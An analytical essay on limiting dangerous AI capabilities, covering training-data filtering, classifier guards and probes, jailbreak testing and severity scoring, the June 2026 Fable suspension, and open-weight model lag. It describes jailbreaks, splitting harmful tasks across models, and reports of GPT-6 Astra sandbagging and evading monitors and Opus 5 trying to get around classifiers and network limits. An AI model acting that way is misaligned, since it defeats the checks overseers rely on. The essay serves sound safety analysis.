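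Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that outsiders needed more detail before they gave up on filtering. He asked how careful Anthropic's filter had been, how much related knowledge the models had lost, and whether the tests were quizzes or long tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own team's work, adding general biology material had made up for most of the harmless knowledge lost.

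O'Brien also questioned the trade-off itself. If only a few scientists need the dual-use knowledge and the danger comes from the general public, a company could pretrain one model on filtered data and give it to more than 99 per cent of users. It could then train a copy on the discarded material and offer that copy to registered biologists. He added that Anthropic was able to debate the drawbacks because its models had other safeguards, while those on an open-weight model are easy to remove.

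Wei published no figures with his account, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge how hard the company tried. O'Brien's figures are public but come from small models and mostly from quizzes. Wei has the better argument about tools, and it applies to open-weight models too, because someone running a filtered model on a laptop can connect it to a search engine without being monitored. O'Brien argues for filtering such models because users can remove most other safeguards, so even a weak barrier is an improvement.

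### Working it out from data

An assistant would have to do new science to design a weapon that does not exist yet, because there would be no design to look up. General-purpose models have begun to do new science in biology.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a design exercise from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model received RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment, but no explanation of what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the exercise to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On average, the model did better than three-quarters of them on both parts. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted how the highest-scoring sequences would perform better than the best human did.

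The model needed statistics, programming and some data to do this, but hardly any biology. Those first three would still be available under a ceiling on pathogen design.

A second exercise did depend on biological knowledge. The model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy would still assemble properly. Opus 5, using reasoning alone, did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on proteins. If a general assistant can make some of the same predictions, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for specialised models achieves less.

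In other versions of the exercise, Anthropic let the model use ESM-2 or train its own protein model on public sequences. An assistant that can do this may not need the missing ability in its own weights, so a ceiling would also have to cover any tools it could access. But neither exercise tested whether a model can reconstruct a field it was never trained on, since Opus 5 had presumably learned ordinary biology.

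### What only a laboratory can supply

Better reasoning cannot make cells grow faster, but it might reduce the number of experiments a project needs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei listed several things that limit even a very intelligent system, including the speed of the outside world and a shortage of good data. Biology has both problems, since experiments often take days or weeks and each depends on the result of the one before. If a project needed 200 experiments in sequence at three days each, it would take 600 days. An assistant that chose its experiments well enough to need only 20 would finish in 60. Amodei estimated a similar speedup, as he thought powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He therefore expected the physical world to slow an AI down but not to stop it.

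Long projects also need judgement that short tests do not measure. Anthropic gave two models 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5, which had matched it on most of the shorter biology tests, tried twice. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on avoiding the second protein. The other produced no designs, and no output at all in its last eight hours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very little evidence, and a superintelligent assistant would presumably not get stuck this way.

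A lack of hands-on skill may remain an obstacle for longer. In the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory, only about four people with a chatbot finished the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. These numbers are so small that only a very large effect would have been detectable. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbot may have made no difference or even hindered the novices.

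Novices gained far more when they worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. These chatbots were evidently much better at supplying knowledge than at guiding hands-on work. A superintelligent assistant might narrow that difference by watching through a camera and correcting each mistake, and robots or a contract laboratory could do some of the work in the novice's place.

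Clumsy hands and slow-growing cells would also hold back a user with the full-strength version, so none of this is really evidence for ceilings. In the formula for expected catastrophes, they lower *s*, the chance that someone who gets past the ceiling succeeds, but leave *q*, the chance of getting past it, unchanged. The physical world helps a ceiling only when the limited assistant has to repeat experiments whose results the full-strength version would already have. That could help a lot in biology, but it helps very little in software or cryptography, where an assistant can test an idea in seconds on an ordinary computer.

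### Splitting the task

An attacker can also misuse a strong model without asking it for anything forbidden. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that did not. The weak model, or a person, broke a harmful task into parts. The strong model solved the difficult but innocent parts, and the weak one did the easy but harmful parts. The pair produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either model alone.

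Jones and colleagues tested refusals, but the same division of labour could defeat a ceiling. A weaker model without a ceiling could supply the specialised facts, while the strong assistant contributed general skills such as planning or data analysis without knowing the forbidden field. The ceiling would still help if the hardest part of the work lay inside that field. That may well be true of a novel weapon, because a weak model cannot supply facts that nobody has discovered.

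Each request in such a scheme can look exactly like legitimate work, and an attacker can send different parts to different companies. A ceiling does not judge requests, so it cannot detect the pattern. A company that monitors its users might detect it, but only if enough of the parts pass through its servers.

### Building an AI without a ceiling

The most direct way around a capability ceiling is to have the assistant build or retrain another AI. The assistant would need to be good at machine learning but wouldn't need to know any biology. Fine-tuning an open-weight model costs at most a few thousand dollars in computing time, and most of the remaining work is engineering: collecting and cleaning documents, and writing and debugging the training program.

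Current models are already good at much of this. Opus 5 passed the highest human threshold on all but two of the AI research tasks that Anthropic once used to show that its models fell short of dangerous ability. On one task it made code run 449 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement on that task with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic still judged the model nowhere near able to replace its research staff, but an attacker only needs to repeat well-documented steps on someone else's model, not to advance the field.

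The list of forbidden capabilities therefore has to include AI research, which could otherwise be used to develop the others. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, that an AI able to amplify intelligence could use that skill to acquire any other skill it lacked. Drexler's AI services that develop new services could also provide forbidden capabilities in this way.

Adding the skills of AI research to the list of forbidden abilities would ruin the assistant for engineers, economists and most scientists, because those skills are programming, statistics and linear algebra. If the list includes every skill that could help someone obtain a forbidden ability, it must also include the skills needed to build an AI, then those needed to write the software for building one, and soon most of what people do with computers.

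At some point the developer has to stop removing abilities and judge requests by their purpose, which requires a use restriction. Purpose is hard to judge from a request for code. A hospital fine-tuning a model on medical notes and an attacker fine-tuning one on virology papers need the same program, and only the documents differ. If the assistant never sees the documents, it can't tell the two requests apart.

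### Claude's hacking ability, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5

Nobody has built a frontier model with a true capability ceiling and then tested whether its general intelligence restored the missing ability. The closest case is a series of Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 while trying to limit their hacking ability.

Anthropic said in April that it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. Measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without those efforts. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the next model, Opus 4.8, was better at cyber tasks.

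Anthropic took a milder approach with Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5, choosing not to train them on cyber tasks, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July. This is much weaker than a ceiling. Nothing suggests that the company removed writing about computer security from pretraining, and it trained both models heavily to write and debug programs, which takes most of the skills needed to find security flaws in them.

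Opus 5 improved at cyber tasks anyway. The table compares it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which was then the strongest Claude model. Anthropic measured these results with its safeguards switched off. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (open-source software) | Targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
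| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench (known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147 (known flaws in a browser) | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench (simulated attack campaigns) | Challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Mythos 5 produced three times as many complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, yet the two models' scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, were well within the margin of error. This is the best evidence in the series that a model can be weaker at one skill without being less capable overall. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributed the weakness partly to training that Anthropic had left out.

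The Opus models may have lagged behind for some reason unrelated to the missing cyber training, such as their size. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to hack either, and described its skill as a consequence of general improvements in areas such as code and reasoning. Yet the research group Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a big jump in AI's ability to exploit weaknesses in code. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sees a wider trend of attack skills emerging as a by-product of general progress. Exploiting a flaw may also be harder than finding one. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on a range of language models, all of them could trigger the known flaws, but only the more recent ones could begin to exploit them.

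The gap also depended on the test. The UK institute ran an early version of Opus 5 through simulated attacks on whole networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. It completed one simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. It got one step further than any earlier model on a better defended network that no model had completed, but was less consistent than Mythos 5 in the later stages. An attacker who can get through a weakly defended network by taking advantage of reused passwords and outdated software may have little need for new exploits.

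Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and reported that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test in its system card. According to 三村, it solved 67.6 per cent of CyScenarioBench, against 61.7 for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0 for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7 per cent in July, so these results are not comparable with the July ones. Within a week, Anthropic had released the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 with cyber limits that it had previously kept for its best models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*).

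It is not established whether Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, so we cannot conclude that general intelligence restored the missing skill in two months. In the summary of Opus 5's system card, Anthropic stated that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. The matching paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such statement, but the omission does not show that Anthropic changed its practice.

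In biology, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not improved over the same two months on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's threshold for novel weapons. The model was nonetheless better at mathematics, science and long professional tasks, so general progress evidently does not improve every skill at once. But Anthropic had not tried to preserve those weaknesses, so later models may not have them.

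If Anthropic again left cyber tasks out of training, general improvement was enough to raise an Opus model's cyber skill to the level of the company's strongest model. If it included them, Anthropic decided the skill was worth having and relied on use restrictions to contain it.

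## Blocking use instead of removing ability, and how jailbreaks test it

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has no ceiling on its hacking or biology abilities. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted users can get. The two differ in their use restrictions, mainly classifiers that monitor each conversation and stop Fable from answering certain requests. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, more than 95 per cent of early sessions never triggered a fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

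### One request to Claude Fable

When a user asks Fable how a certain virus gets into human cells, the classifiers check whether the exchange concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which here means collecting Fable's answers in bulk to train a competing model. If a classifier triggers, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

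According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a similar guard that works in two stages. A probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so pasting in a sensitive paper can trigger a fallback.

For a flagged request, the fallback acts like a ceiling, because the model that answers is less able to do the dangerous task. A student whose harmless question triggers the classifier also still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic can reasonably flag more questions than if each one ended in a refusal.

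The arrangement has changed little since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, says that flagged cybersecurity requests normally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Fable has improved a good deal since June, so flagged users now lose more capability when they are switched to another model. Cheaper models also need safeguards as they improve. Constantin reports that Sonnet 5.5 has hacking skills comparable to Opus 5's, and that riskier cyber requests to Sonnet 5.5 go to Sonnet 5 instead.

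### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to find misuse that got through. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the production classifiers. The tests use a fixed set of prompts from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse.

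OpenAI also offers models to approved security professionals, and the models' test results help show how much the standard safeguards block. The Next Web reports that in an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of advanced hacking requests, while Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5 per cent. The safeguards account for only part of that difference, because OpenAI built the cyber model by training Sol further on these tasks.

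EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the current version, GPT-6.2, arrived in November with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says may hinder some security research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a company might want several layers of safeguards. SecureBio tested one underlying model with different safeguards switched on. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although earlier models had refused them in the same situation. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had compensated for a weakness in the model's own training.

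### Training a guard from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method Anthropic uses to train its guards. The method starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and reword them, or disguise them with known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The team fine-tunes a language model on these examples and on ordinary harmless text. One classifier checks the user's input. Another estimates at every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. To block something new, the company changes the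 rules, generates new examples and trains again.

The team offered 405 people up to $15,000 each for a jailbreak that extracted answers to ten forbidden questions. In over 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers, and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The figures for this version come from automated tests, not from the human testers, who had attacked the prototype.

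Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the guard much cheaper by using the guarded model's own internal activity. Their first stage is a linear probe, which calculates

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of the model's internal activations, *w* and *b* are numbers set in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations.

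If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This happened with 5.5 per cent of real traffic. The table shows how four designs performed against paid testers. A high-risk breach is a jailbreak that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
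|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the security gain is less so. At the older design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

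Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the fourth design, roughly one person's working year. In the earlier example with 800 would-be mass murderers, each could have at most a 1 in 80,000 chance of getting past the guard in a year. One person-year of testing that finds one serious breach, even a partial one, is weak evidence of whether a guard meets that standard. Attackers with their own superintelligent assistants might also search for breaches much faster than the testers did.

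A jailbreak that gets past the guard may also leave the attacker with worse help. Cunningham and colleagues found that two kinds of disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. The difference between the two results suggests that a better disguise could reduce the score by less.

### The safety margin

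If 8 billion people each sent ten requests a day, the guard would block 40 million of them daily at a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. Nearly all would come from people with no bad intentions. A company could not have people check that many, so the guard would have to be accurate without human review.

Fable's guard deliberately blocks much more than that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. If the boundary lies well short of the dangerous requests, an attacker who gets slightly past it still hasn't reached them. Anthropic calls this gap a safety margin and made it wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

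For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses such as ransomware, and also high-risk dual-use work such as writing exploits, which security professionals do legitimately. They should allow benign work such as debugging. Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, falls in between, and Fable blocks a large fraction of it as part of its margin.

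The margin also caught some benign work. CSO reported that Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had routine incident response and basic forensic work rerouted to Opus 4.8 in early tests, although Anthropic lists incident response as benign. The announcement's figure of fewer than 5 per cent of sessions is an overall rate, and some kinds of work are affected much more often. Mowshowitz notes that Fable's classifiers triggered 42 per cent of the time on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult technical tasks.

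The figure for Opus 5 was 5 per cent. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable's, because it let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code and blocked only riskier work, such as writing exploits or scanning software without its source code. Opus 5 was also worse at exploiting flaws, so a user would gain less if the classifiers missed a harmful request. Mowshowitz saw little change in resistance to attack and wondered why Anthropic couldn't narrow Fable's margin in the same way.

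Fable launched with almost everything in biology blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months. By 7 August, the company had rewritten the constitution with outside experts' advice, described the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. These changes cut blocked biology requests by 85 per cent. Users could ask Fable about symptoms and laboratory results, but dual-use work still went to Opus 5. Some of that work is plainly beneficial, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

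### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a user into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them, in effect giving the user the full-strength version for that subject.

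A non-expert planning a biological attack needs help with many steps and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak can still be enough for a skilled attacker who needs help with only one step.

Before Fable's release, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants them to require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps records of Fable conversations for 30 days partly for this purpose. That is a reasonable aim for hacking, where an attacker often needs many attempts, but it is less reassuring for a contagious pathogen.

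### The suspension of June 2026

Fable faced its first serious test within two days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) relies largely on unnamed sources for its account of the test, and the two sides' versions differ in places.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times beforehand and heard no objection. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

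An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

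Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and no ability unique to Mythos.

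Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

The administration acted partly because Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, sources told Axios. An official said that before any model at Mythos's level was released, the government had to make sure its own security systems could withstand it. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* adds that officials saw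 export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem.

The evidence on Amazon's finding favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. But the government still had reason to worry. Somebody had got past the guard within two days, and the guard was there to restrict the strongest hacking model in the world. With only hours to decide, officials would have found it hard to tell a minor breach from the first sign of a universal one. Getting past the guard would have been far less alarming if Fable had lacked the ability to hack.

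### A scale for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale so that companies and governments could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google (the developer of Gemini 4) and other partners. The draft covers cybersecurity only and has four parts:

| Part | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker far beyond existing tools, to the point of helping experts |
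| Breadth | One method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The method is already public or easy to find |

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Assessors cannot lower the final level, but they can raise it if they think the sum is too low for the danger. They may need to raise it for a secret, laborious jailbreak that unlocks something catastrophic, because it would score low on two of the four parts.

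Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score 0 because other models could do the same work. The company uses Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, as an example. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same result today would score 0 because every scanner detects it.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if a competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable would score lower even though the world had become more dangerous.

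### Compared with a true ceiling

The suspension shows that a company can change use restrictions quickly, which is their main advantage. Anthropic had a new classifier within three weeks of Amazon's report and a rewritten biology guard within two months of release. Changing a capability ceiling might have required it to repeat pretraining. The same flexibility also lets a company loosen its guard under commercial pressure, or leave it off by mistake, as Anthropic did with its contractors' conversations.

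A ceiling has its clearest advantage over blocking when someone steals the weights. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos's weights too, without the classifiers. Companies therefore have to guard the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company encrypts saved copies of Astra and isolates its internal systems. A thief who took a model with a ceiling would still have to restore the missing ability, though that may not take much work.

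Classifiers and ceilings each have advantages against jailbreaks. A classifier can stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt, which a ceiling can't do. It also leaves a record of failed attempts, which helps the company find attackers before they succeed. But if a classifier fails completely, the attacker gets everything the model can do, whereas a ceiling still leaves the attacker with some work to do.

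A use restriction usually burdens legitimate users less than a ceiling does. Most people never notice it, and a company can lift it for a vetted vaccine researcher, whereas a ceiling applies to everyone. But a restriction with a wide safety margin can mistake an ordinary question for a dangerous one, which a ceiling does not do, and this burden falls mainly on people who work close to the forbidden subjects. Judging by the 42 per cent on Frontier-Bench, that group is not small.

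### Can a weaker guard judge a superintelligence?

Weaker models already guard stronger ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, a classifier built from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 screens the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. This can work because recognising a forbidden subject is easier than giving expert help with it. A librarian can tell that a book is about virology without being able to write it. OpenAI's biology safeguards rely on this too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the fast first stage of those safeguards checks only whether the content concerns biology.

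Blocking use stops working when the guard can't tell what a request is about. A superintelligent assistant might invent a weapon that belongs to no known field, or break the work into steps that each look like ordinary engineering. The user wouldn't have to understand the steps if the assistant could order the materials and run the machines. A guard less capable than the assistant would then have to judge consequences it couldn't work out.

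Probes are the best reason for optimism, because a probe reads the stronger model's internal representations. If a superintelligence represents a plan as dangerous, a simple probe might detect this even when nobody could see the danger in the text. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier, and the two worked better together because they made different mistakes. But the probe learned from examples of known dangers that existing models and people could label. Nobody knows whether it would detect a danger unlike any of them.

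A probe might also fail if the model tried to evade it. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning, not its activations, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. Still, Anthropic recorded occasional attempts by Opus 5 to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use. An assistant with a strong enough drive to help its user could try to get around the probe to complete a task.

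A company could instead have a second copy of the superintelligence judge the first. The copy would understand the answers, but it would cost far more to run than a probe. It might also share the original's weaknesses, so a prompt that misled the original could also mislead the copy.

The remaining option is a wider margin, with a guard that allows only what it can clearly identify as safe. Anthropic did this with biology in June, when it blocked nearly the whole subject until it had a better classifier. The more capable the assistant becomes relative to its guard, the more of its best work the guard will fail to identify as safe, including new medicines and materials. A use restriction could then deprive legitimate users of as much as a ceiling would, while anyone who stole the weights would still get the full ability.

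## Competing models without ceilings

A ceiling on Claude does not limit other companies' models. An attacker who can't get help from one assistant will try another, so everyone's safety depends on the least restricted model that is strong enough to be dangerous. If that model runs on its developer's servers, a government can at least order the developer to withdraw it, as the White House did with Fable. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. How long a ceiling is useful therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up with the first dangerous closed one.

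### Four to seven months

The best estimates of this lag are for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. For each open model, AISI found the closed models that scored about the same and counted the months between their releases.

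The main test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty from technical novice to expert. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

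AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result using a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests into one scale and rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent. On a well-known public test, the gap was only 12 points. Public tests can leak into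 training data, so estimates that rely on them may understate the lag.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |

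To see what such a lag means in ability, it helps to know how fast the frontier moves. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and in early 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. With a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *D* months, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

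2^(*L*/*D*)

A lag of four to seven months means the best closed model can do tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can, using the older doubling time, or 1.8 to 2.8 times as long using the newer one. If the best open-weight model could do tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best closed model could do tasks that take 14 to 28 hours.

A factor of two can decide whether an attack works at all. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest closed models took full control of the program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 was only slightly behind those models in time, but it completely lacked the most dangerous skill. Three weeks after the two institutes published these results, Z.ai announced a model with much more of that skill.

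### What is known about biology

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, which finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may be even smaller in science. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on CAISI's test of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 92.9, which is well within the margin of error, though the test is now too easy to separate strong models.

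OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss by fine-tuning it, and the resulting model came close to o3 on biology tests. OpenAI had released o3 about four months before gpt-oss. Because OpenAI made both, this comparison shows how quickly a leading company can give away a model close to its own best, but it is little evidence of how quickly a rival can catch up.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

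Anthropic and OpenAI first switched on their stronger biology safeguards in May and July 2025, as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with known weapons. If open-weight models lag in biology about as much as they do in hacking, they reached the same point by spring 2026, ten months later, which is the longest lag AISI has measured. A ceiling against known weapons would then have to go into the open-weight models coming out now. There is more time to add one against novel weapons, because Anthropic judges that its own models still fall short there.

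### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". The model has 753 billion weights. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The company writes that as it scaled up post-training, cyber ability grew faster than it had expected.

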